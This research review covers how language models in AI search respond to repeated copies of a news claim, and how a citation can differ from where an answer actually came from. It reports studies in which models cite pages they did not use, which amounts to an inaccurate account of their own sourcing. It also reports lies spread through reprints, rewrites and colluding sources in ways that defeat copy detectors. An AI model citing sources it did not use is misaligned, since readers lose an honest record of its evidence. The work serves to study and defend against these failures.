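In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found a similar decline. They let models answer a question, inserted a wrong answer into the conversation and asked again. In a test with two models, a single unattributed line changed 92 percent of the correct answers, while six identical lines changed 75 percent. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51 percent for one speaker to 63 percent for six. Hu and Qu think that many identical lines may begin to look like tampering. If so, the models are reacting to how the text looks, and the number of reports alone will not predict their answers.

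Prior knowledge limits the effect of copies. When the false claims contradicted well-known facts, phi4 accepted 7 percent of them with no report and 24 percent with three copies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6 and 16 percent. A question about this morning's news is closer to the experiment with invented people, because the model cannot have learned the answer in training.

### Telling the model that the reports share a source

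A search system that detects a copy chain could tell the model about it. Metales and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, they added a note after the reports to explain that all of them were reprints of one agency story and counted as one source. In the other, they provided a table listing each report's outlet and original source, without telling the model what to do with the information.

| Model | Three copies | With the note | With the table |
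|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but had no effect on phi4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning that the claim was unreliable. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. If it had counted the three reprints as one report, it would have accepted about 64 percent of the false claims, as it did after a single report.

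Two further tests support this reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance did not rise when the researchers falsely described the copies as independent reports. But it fell from 100 to 36 percent when they described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story.

The forced choice between True and False probably exaggerates the overreaction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer Unsure, it accepted only 11 percent of the false claims after one report, and it answered Unsure every time the note was present. The difference between one report and three labelled copies was therefore 11 points instead of 64.

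A warning like this is useful when it is correct. But if a search system mistook two independent investigations for copies and labelled them as one source, the warning could lead the model to reject true news.

### When repetition outweighs a better source

In those tests, the models received only reports that agreed. Search results often disagree, as they would if a system retrieved both the agency's corrected page and the Gazette's reprint. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts in 13 models with freely available weights and 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which version was correct.

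The sources were fictional too. With one table from each source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then took the detail from the least trusted group, social media users, and gave it extra support in three ways:

- They showed the table twice, attributed to two different users. All 13 models now preferred the users' version to the government's, and the probability that the models gave to each answer shifted by an average of 34 percentage points.
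- They showed it twice under the same user's name. Again, all 13 preferred the repeated version, with an average shift of 30 points.
- They showed it once, with both users' names above it. The models kept their preference for the government, and the shift was only 6 points.

Printing the same text twice therefore had a much larger effect than naming a second source. Llama 3.2, one of the 13 models, had accepted no false claims in the fact-checking test when three copies came from one outlet. A difference between the tasks may explain this apparent conflict. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two equally plausible answers, so even a slight effect of repetition could decide the answer. In the fact-checking test, a model could reject the claim.

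Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues asked them to assess the sources' credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." In most cases the models did not return to the preferences they had shown without repetition. The researchers got better results by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preference between sources.

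Copies still influence language models after they are reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Up to ten distinct documents changed 63 to 68 percent of the answers, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70 to 77 percent.

In Llama 3.1 70B, one or two distinct documents had more effect than the same number of paraphrases, and paraphrases had the greater effect only as their number grew. When Naphade began with one document on each side, repetition had less effect, and distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did. Retrieving a page that disagrees may therefore offer some protection against repeated claims, although smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases.

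Repetition can also have almost no effect. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,900 questions about fictional events and gave them documents that all supported the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1 percent with five copies of it and 71.6 percent with five paraphrases. Its accuracy rose to 87.8 percent with five documents of different kinds, such as a news report and an encyclopedia entry.

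These results are compatible with the others because Ross and colleagues gave the models no wrong answer that competed with the copied one, and they measured the models' accuracy, not their confidence. In the car plant example, extra reprints would matter little if every page gave 4,000, because the system would probably answer 4,000 anyway. They could matter a great deal if the results also included the agency's corrected page.

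People have a similar bias, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem more accurate. People also overcount repeated messages, but within limits. In an experiment in *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022), participants who saw a message six times counted, on average, about one message too many. The evidence that language models share the illusory truth effect is less settled than some papers imply. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that an early demonstration used a single model that is no longer available, and reports from its own tests that the effect varies between models.

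### Showing the model one report per chain

A search system can avoid relying on the model's judgement by removing copies before the model reads the results. Metales and colleagues tested this with a small language model that learned new facts from a simulated news stream. A second model selected which claims the first should learn.

Each simulated world had 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half of the true claims came from a single chain, and the rest came from two or three independent chains. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten verbatim copies. A simulated detector had a 92 percent chance of linking each copy to its chain, the rate the researchers had measured on edited reprints.

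Simple counting rules did badly. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains let in half of the true claims and 57 percent of the lies. The rule failed whenever the detector missed a copy, because the missed copy looked like a second chain. The chance of missing at least one of ten copies is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

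The figure would be 81 percent with twenty copies, so anyone trying to spread a lie could defeat the rule by publishing more copies. The rule also rejected every true story that only one outlet had reported.

Using the chains to choose what the judge reads worked better. In this version, the judge saw only the earliest report from each detected chain and then decided whether to accept the claim:

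| Judge | Copied lies accepted: all reports | Copied lies accepted: one per chain | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies reduced the share of copied lies that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by at most 4.2 points on average. The improvement was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because removing copies doesn't help when a judge already accepts a lie after the first report.

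A model that judges claims poorly still does so with the filter. When Llama 3.2 saw every report, 41 percent of the claims it accepted were lies. Showing it one report per chain lowered this to 33 percent, but if it had accepted every claim, the figure would have been 25 percent.

### Rewrites and colluding sources

The filter can remove only the copies that the software detects. In the simulation, the ordinary text-similarity detector linked none of the reworded copies, so phi4 accepted 67 percent of the reworded lies with or without the filter. Adding the entity-novelty test, which checks whether a later report has new names and figures, reduced this to 41 percent, but phi4 accepted 59 percent when the rewriter also invented a few details.

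The results were better when the researchers ran the detectors on real articles. They inserted the claims into 15,084 news articles, used both detectors to group them, and again showed the judge one report per chain:

| How the lie spread | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
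| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The results improved partly because the missed rewrites were concentrated in a few chains. If misses had been independent, 46 percent of the chains of ten plain rewrites would have contained at least one miss, but only 15 percent did. The figures for reprints are partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those chains. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem, but all the rewrites came from one language model. Because the entity-novelty test misses most articles that journalists write from a shared source, many ordinary rewrites would still reach the judge as separate reports.

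Removing the copies reduced acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, so it accepted fewer of both without the copies.

The filter had no effect on collusion, in which two sources agree on a lie and each publishes its own account. Neither copies the other, so their articles show no sign of the connection. Honest reporters can cause the same problem. If two of them separately phone the plant's press officer, who gives both the wrong figure, their articles will share an error but very little text.

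Removing copies can also hide signs that a story has been corrected. The agency's corrected page and the Gazette's outdated reprint are similar enough to join one chain, so the model would receive only one of them. If the system can read the agency's page and treats it as the earliest, the model gets the agency's figure of 400. If the agency blocks the crawler, the model may get the Gazette's 4,000. In both cases, the filter removes the conflicting figure that would suggest a correction. Keeping one page for each version of a disputed figure would preserve the conflict without giving six reprints more weight than the agency's page.

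### When several models agree

A system might try to catch errors by asking several models, or several runs of one model, to check an answer. If they all read the same pages, their agreement has the same weakness as agreement among reprints. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied groups of five agents that each read the same posts, which were accurate but did not establish the rumour being tested. Agents often accepted the rumour anyway, and the acceptance rate stayed above 50 percent whether the group took a majority vote or another model reviewed the posts and the agents' reports.

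Models can also make the same mistakes because of similar training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. A standard formula shows what this does to the value of their agreement. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

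n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Even a modest correlation therefore removes about two thirds of the apparent evidence. If the correlation were 1, as it is among exact copies, ten judges would provide only as much evidence as one.

### From experiments to AI search systems

These experiments do not show how often copies mislead people who use AI search systems. Hu and Qu tested models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and Ross and colleagues tested models with 1 to 12 billion. Metales and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama 3.2 and phi4, along with two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which are no longer Google's newest. Size alone does not seem to solve the problem, because repetition reversed the preferences of even the 72-billion-parameter model that Schuster and colleagues tested. Newer models might still do better, especially if developers train them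 to compare sources.

The prompts were also much simpler than real search results. The fact-checking models read an outlet's name and one sentence, whereas a search system may give the model whole passages with bylines, dates and links, some of which could reveal that the pages share a source. A search engine may also remove many near-duplicates before the model sees the results, as Google does when it picks one page to represent a group, but query fan-out could bring several reprints back. None of these experiments measured how many copies of a story reach the model in a commercial product, or whether removing them changes its answers.

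Benchmarks can overlook the problem even when they use real search results. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions and had experts classify any disagreement among the pages. If the relevant pages gave equivalent answers, the experts labelled the question "no conflict", and the ideal response was a direct answer that expressed no uncertainty. The classification has no category for pages that agree because they are copies. If a system retrieved only the six uncorrected reprints, this standard would favour answering "4,000" without qualification.

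*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the grader to trace each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the claim, and to group pages that share one. Syndicated copies of the same article count once, as do articles based on the same press release. A summary stating that several outlets report something does not add a root. By this rule, an answer that cites the Gazette and the five other uncorrected reprints has one source, the agency's report.

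## Did the cited page produce the answer?

In most cases researchers have tested, the cited page did produce the answer. In an experiment on six open-weight models, researchers traced between 1 and 16 percent of claims to parametric memory, and all but the smallest models cited pages for those claims about as often as for other claims. No method in the experiment could reliably identify these citations. Even deleting the cited page and asking again may reveal little when several pages carry the same text.

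### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of citations that earlier evaluations often treated as one. A citation is correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful only if the page also influenced the model.

Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose one retrieved page states that the capital is Berlin. A model can take the answer from that page and cite it, which is faithful. It can also answer from memory and then cite the page because it agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and link either way. The difference shows only when the model matches its remembered answer to the wrong page, for instance one about Berlin's nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin".

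Citations cannot be faithful in systems that write an answer first and then search for supporting pages, because those pages could not have influenced the answer.

Post-rationalisation resembles citing a paper without reading it, which Simkin and Roychowdhury thought was the norm for famous papers. In both cases the claim came from somewhere other than the cited work. Unlike the scholar, though, the model processed every word of the cited page, and it is uncertain whether the page affected the answer. The page may also have had a partial effect, for example by turning a shaky recollection into a confident statement, which a yes-or-no definition of faithfulness can't capture.

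A post-rationalised link works just as well as a faithful one for a reader who only wants to check a claim. The harm is that the model can pass over a page that contradicts its memory when it selects what to cite. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

### Changing a fact on the page

To find out where a claim came from, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the facts in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, has four steps:

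1. Give the model a question and five passages, and keep its answer.
2. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. Replace that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask the question again with the edited passages.

The model took the number from the passages if the new answer contains the false number, and from memory if it still contains the original. The researchers set most other cases aside as undetermined.

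One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the film's year as 1977, which was also the year in the passages. The researchers then changed the year in the passages to 1952. The model again wrote that Jerry Reed played the character in the 1977 film, and it cited three passages. None of them now contained 1977, so the year must have come from the model's memory.

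When they made a similar change to a question about the first iPhone, the same model followed the passages and answered June 29, 1967. The answer is obviously wrong, but the citation correctly identifies the source of the date.

A model probably relies less on memory for questions about breaking news. If an experimenter changed 4,000 to 7,000 on every page about the car plant, the model would very probably answer 7,000, because its training ended before the closure. It is more likely to rely on memory for background facts, such as the year the plant opened.

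### How often the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each model, mostly with passages from Wikipedia. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Usable claims | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Page claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
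| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the page. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claim, probably because they were worse at following the required format.

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, since the rates for the 3B, 7B and 14B models were too close to rank with confidence. The model's family mattered at least as much as its size. Llama's rate was about twice that of the Qwen model closest in size, and higher than that of a Qwen model with nearly twice as many parameters.

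The rates also depend on how false the new date is:

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an implausible date is good judgement, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. In one case the software changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, because it treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and rescaled the others. The model kept 1037, but this is weak evidence about where it first got that date, because 1866 is implausible for a medieval empire. The rates for the smallest changes, 4.6 and 8.5 percent, are better estimates.

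Even with a small edit, the test shows only whether the model uses the page or its memory when the two conflict. Before the edit they agreed, and either could have produced the answer. A model that normally copies dates from the page may fall back on memory only because the edited date looks wrong, which would make the measured rate of answers from memory too high. The rate would be too low if a model answered from memory at first but followed the page once it was edited, as some models may do.

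Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the page's false value but questioned it. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its records, it reported the false value, mentioned the true one and objected to the source. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the page. Without them, the model's memory rate would be 20.0 percent instead of 13.3 percent.

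Adding four worked examples of cited answers to the prompt also raised the share of claims for which Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory, from 5.4 percent to 12.6 percent. The number of retrieved passages had no detectable effect.

### One forgotten copy of the date

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the researchers had edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year after they changed the year in its text to 2029. If the model took 2016 from the title, the test wrongly attributed the answer to memory.

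The mistake was discovered when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and the mistake caused 15 of those disagreements. Correcting it lowered the rate from 12.4 to 6.5 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama. The problem is harder for an experimenter who edits web pages, because a reprint can contain the old figure in its headline, a photo caption or its web address.

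In a second round, three people each judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers under the corrected method. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 83 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the page while objecting to it.

### What the test leaves out

The method works only for numbers. About 70 percent of answers to the main set of questions contained a suitable number, but only 16.5 percent of long explanations did, and 21.8 percent of answers that listed items. Together, those two sets yielded only seven claims from memory. The software could also split a number at its comma and take "000" from "4,000", so it might mishandle the figure in the car plant story. Between 19 and 24 percent of records were undetermined, and if they differ from the rest, the rates are inaccurate.

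The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and no closed commercial model took part. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that bigger models would rely on memory more, but a test of commercial models suggests the opposite. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the models answered before they were shown the sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1 percent and GPT-5.5's to 84.0 percent. All the models followed the sentence less often when the fact was well known.

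That experiment involved no citations, and one blunt sentence is easier to follow than five passages. It still shows that substitution can work on closed models, because the experimenter only needs to control the text given to the models. But in a commercial AI search system, the company controls that text.

### Where the figure of 57 percent comes from

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, a far higher rate than any Abbas and colleagues found, but the two groups used different tests. Wallat's team had Cohere's Command-R+ answer a question, then copied a few words of the answer into another document and asked again to see whether the model would cite that document for those words.

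Researchers asked a model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name, along with the two documents it had cited before. This happened with 12 percent of randomly chosen documents, 55 percent of documents the model had already cited for something else, and 57 percent of documents it had judged relevant but not cited.

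The 57 percent is therefore the share of doctored documents that the model cited (273 of 476), not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It excludes runs in which the model did not repeat the copied words. The 273 cases are 39 percent of all 702 attempts.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, the tests detect different faults, because planted words reveal a citation without support, while an edited number reveals an answer produced without the page. Second, the 57 percent comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour. Third, unedited titles inflate the rates in substitution tests, as happened in their own first version. The third reason is a sound warning, but it can't explain a result from Wallat and colleagues, who did not substitute anything. The other two are enough to explain the gap. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken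 the name from a genuine source and then added a careless citation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on Qwen2.5-7B and got much lower rates. The model cited the doctored passage for 14.0 percent of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, 9.1 and 14.8 percent on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

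Citation rules probably explain part of the difference. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so a doctored passage could be cited only by replacing the original. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could cite a doctored passage alongside the original.

Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with a run that lacked the planted words. When they doctored passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the new answer still cited 79 to 90 percent of them somewhere. The rate without the planted words was 100 percent, so the planted words did not raise it.

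They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

### How a model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why citations move so easily. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. This technique, activation patching, shows which parts of a model affect a decision.

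For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The model's early layers encoded that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers combined this signal with others. Swapping the internal values at the question's word "Uganda" between the runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although they should be if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there.

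Van Dort and Heuss conclude that shallow matching can determine whether a model cites a source, and that this matching runs alongside the process that produces the answer. In further tests that support this, they strengthened the parts of the model involved by 20 percent. The model then supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had been missing, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. But they did not trace how the model produced the answers, so they only inferred that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

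If AI search systems match names in this way, the matching does not favor the original over a copy, because the agency's page and the Gazette's reprint mention the same plant and company.

A model that relies on memory can still cite correctly. *FACTUM* (2026), another study of model internals, found that correct citations were associated with stronger recall from the model's weights, and that the pattern changed with model size.

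### Why detectors fall short

The usual automatic check on a citation is natural language inference, in which software tests whether one text entails another. Abbas and colleagues found that this check could not show whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the cited page. Its average AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and three other verifiers did little better. Checking only the cited passage didn't help.

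They explain this as a structural flaw, because a model that answers from memory cites a page that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, and no support check can overcome it. But it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the original number from every passage, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory claims matched the passages it cited. A careful check should have caught the mismatch, yet the verifier gave these claims a higher average score than the genuine ones. The experiment therefore also shows a simpler weakness: common verifiers can overlook a wrong number. Such a verifier might accept the agency's corrected page as support for "4,000".

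The researchers compared ten methods on the same claims. They fall into groups according to what they measure:

| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| How the model's prediction of the number changes without the pages | 0.79 |
| How its prediction of the whole sentence changes without the pages | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

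The best methods need the model's internal probabilities, which closed models do not expose. The researchers also made the task easier by specifying which number to examine. When one of these methods had to search the whole answer for a suspicious number, its AUC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

More fundamentally, these methods detect whether a model can produce an answer without the passages, but the model may still take that answer from the cited page. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited page for 191 of them and relied on memory for only 29. A detector that flags every claim the model can produce unaided would mostly flag sound citations.

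At best, 45 percent of flags were right. If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed memory claim, flagging pays only when more than half of the flags are right. More generally, if a miss is c times as harmful, the required share is:

1 / (1 + c)

With c = 3, it falls to 25 percent. A publisher of medical answers might accept that trade, but the benefit varied by model. At a ratio of three to one, flagging reduced the total cost of errors by 32 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and not at all for three of the other models.

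### When several pages carry the same fact

Copies limit what an experimenter can learn from deleting a page, although deletion seems a more direct test. Suppose the search results contain the Gazette's page and the five other uncorrected reprints. If the experimenter removes the Gazette's page and the system still answers "4,000", the page was not necessary, but the system may have used it the first time and then switched to another reprint. If the experimenter removes all six and the answer changes, the first answer depended on the agency's original report, but neither result shows which reprint the system used.

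Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents that repeat facts, such as a report that gives a figure in a chart and again in its summary. They took questions that each model had answered correctly, hid the location that a benchmark listed as the source, and then hid every copy they knew of:

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed source hidden | Still correct with all known copies hidden |
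|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56 percent of the questions, depending on the model, the answer remained when the researchers hid the listed source but not when they hid every copy. A test that hides only one location would wrongly suggest that these answers did not depend on the document. Some answers remained even with every copy hidden because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo. The samples are small, and the researchers chose them to include copies, so the percentages do not describe documents in general.

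More elaborate deletion methods have the same problem. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage contributed. When the fact had a copy, the listed source received only about a third of its usual score, because the method divided the credit among the copies.

Hiding whole groups of copies works better but requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector, and hiding the copies it found achieved 78 percent of the extra effect of hiding every known copy. Across whole documents, the detector found only 55 percent of the pages with copies. On the web, rewritten copies would make detection harder.

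Another approach deliberately splits credit among sources. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and assigns credit using Shapley values, which average what each source adds across every possible order of adding them. If the agency's story and a rival's independent report support a point equally well, each gets half the credit. If six reprints replace the agency's story, each of the seven pages gets one seventh, so the agency's report gets six sevenths in total. The method would have to group the copies first to avoid this. It also can't show whether a page influenced the model, because it scores only support.

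When pages support the same fact, layout can affect how citations are divided among them. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took searches by GPT-5.4 and found pairs of pages that supported the same fact, excluding syndicated copies. They rewrote one page of each pair both as plain prose and with headings and lists, then had the model write its answer again from otherwise identical search results. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer than the plain one, but the total number of citations did not rise. It remained uncertain whether structure made the model more likely to cite the page at all.

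The model cited 85 percent of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list and 43 percent of those that first appeared in fifth place, probably mostly because better pages tend to rank higher. When the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair, the difference between positions was only 8 percentage points, and it disappeared in a second test.

The model's choices also varied by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh ran identical inputs twice, whether the model cited a page changed in 15 percent of cases. If an experimenter deletes one reprint and the link moves from the Gazette to the radio station, a single run can't show that the deletion caused the change.

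## Do corrections and retractions reach the copies that AI systems read?

Corrections and retractions often do not reach the copies that AI systems read. A correction changes the publisher's own page, but copies elsewhere keep the old text until someone updates them. In one month of 2018, the Associated Press (AP) corrected 149 stories, and uncorrected versions of more than half of them stayed online at other outlets. AI systems also repeat findings from retracted papers without mentioning the retraction, but few studies can show whether the cause was an unmarked copy, an outdated index or the model's training.

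### How a correction travels

In the car plant example, the agency's correction from 4,000 to 400 reached only four of the ten reprints. Subscribers usually paste agency stories into their own publishing software, according to Poynter (2018), the website of a US journalism institute. A reprint therefore changes only if an editor at the subscribing outlet finds and edits it.

A search engine's index also holds a copy of the agency's page from the crawler's last visit. If the crawler came at eleven on Monday and does not return until Wednesday, a system that relies on the index on Tuesday will read 4,000 under the agency's own address. A system that stores page text itself has one more copy to refresh. A user who clicks the link will find 400 and may notice the mismatch. On the Gazette's page, the user would find the same 4,000 that the system read, with no mismatch to notice.

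Training data can preserve the old number for longer. If a developer collected web pages on Monday morning, a model trained on them may learn the figure 4,000, and later edits to those pages will not change the model.

Some publishers correct factual errors online without alerting readers. *Memory Holes and Permanent Errors* (Wilner, 2020) cites a survey of 665 magazines in which 45 percent did this. If the agency did the same, its page would disagree with the Gazette's, and neither page would show which figure was out of date.

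Other corrections appear as separate articles. In *Correction*, Bauder (2017) changed an AP figure for New York Times subscriptions from 1.85 million to 1.61 million. The news site CFJC Today published the correction this way, with the corrected story below it. An outlet that did this after publishing the first version would have two pages with different figures, and a search could return either.

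### Uncorrected news stories

Poynter's analysis is the most direct measurement of whether news corrections reach reprints. It covered the corrections AP issued between 20 January and 19 February 2018 and found uncorrected versions at outlets including CBS News and the Chicago Tribune. Poynter counted stories, so the result does not show what share of all reprints stayed wrong, and it did not explain how it searched for reprints.

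An error can remain in copies of a story after the source corrects it, as one earlier case shows. In July 2017, AP reported that the Ukrainian journalist Volodymyr Volovodyuk had been beaten to death. He had survived, and AP corrected the story six days later. Poynter still found the uncorrected version on the sites of the Seattle Times, ABC News and Fox News, among others. AP's head of standards told Poynter that the agency must issue corrections promptly, but outlets are responsible for applying them.

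Some outlets do post corrections to stories they reprint. After AP corrected a 2014 story about children's graves in Ireland, which hundreds of sites had picked up, iMediaEthics' *Irish children in septic tank mass graves?* found at least two outlets that had posted the correction with their reprints.

Licensed databases have had the same problem. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Cosgrove, Norelli and Putnam looked up eight articles in 2003 that publishers had corrected, mostly after scandals over plagiarism or invented material. LexisNexis had attached the correction to five of the eight. EBSCO, ProQuest and Gale each carried between three and seven of the articles and had attached no corrections. Three of the four companies replied that they acted on publishers' instructions, but at least one publisher, the Boston Globe, was itself still selling a plagiarised column without a warning.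 Wilner later found that quotes invented by the New York Times reporter Jayson Blair remained in ProQuest without a note.

### Retracted papers outside the journal

A journal that retracts a paper withdraws it from the scientific record but usually leaves the text online with a notice. The researcher Phil Davis looked for copies of 1,779 retracted biomedical articles on sites that publishers did not control. He found 321 public copies, and only 15 (5 percent) included a retraction statement (*The Secret Life of Retracted Articles*, The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012).

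PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, held 138 of the copies, and personal, laboratory and departmental pages at educational institutions held 94. Another 24 were on commercial sites, which used them to promote products such as dietary supplements. The PubMed database showed retraction notices in its records, but a Google search could take readers straight to the PubMed Central text, which had none. Davis points out that authors have little incentive to replace a copy they posted years earlier.

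Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, found that 27 of 46 retracted Covid-19 articles (59 percent) were still available without being marked as retracted, 15 as full text and 12 as abstracts. One retracted article, which claimed a link between 5G and Covid-19, was on at least 60 websites. Some of the unmarked versions were on the preprint servers that had first published them, so citing the original does not guarantee seeing the retraction.

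Journals' own sites are better at marking retractions, but they don't mark all of them. *Visibility of retractions* examined 233 retracted articles and found that 60 percent had a notice, 22 percent had none, and publishers had deleted the other 18 percent. Deletion removes the page where a notice would be easiest to find and leaves any outside copies in place.

Whether a tool receives notice of a retraction also depends on the database it uses. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) describes a comparison of 150 retracted papers in which PubMed labelled all of them as retracted and EBSCO's CINAHL database labelled none.

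### Citations after retraction

Retraction greatly reduces citations but does not end them. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, or about two citations per paper that year. Roughly one biomedical paper in 200 cites a paper that was retracted in an earlier year.

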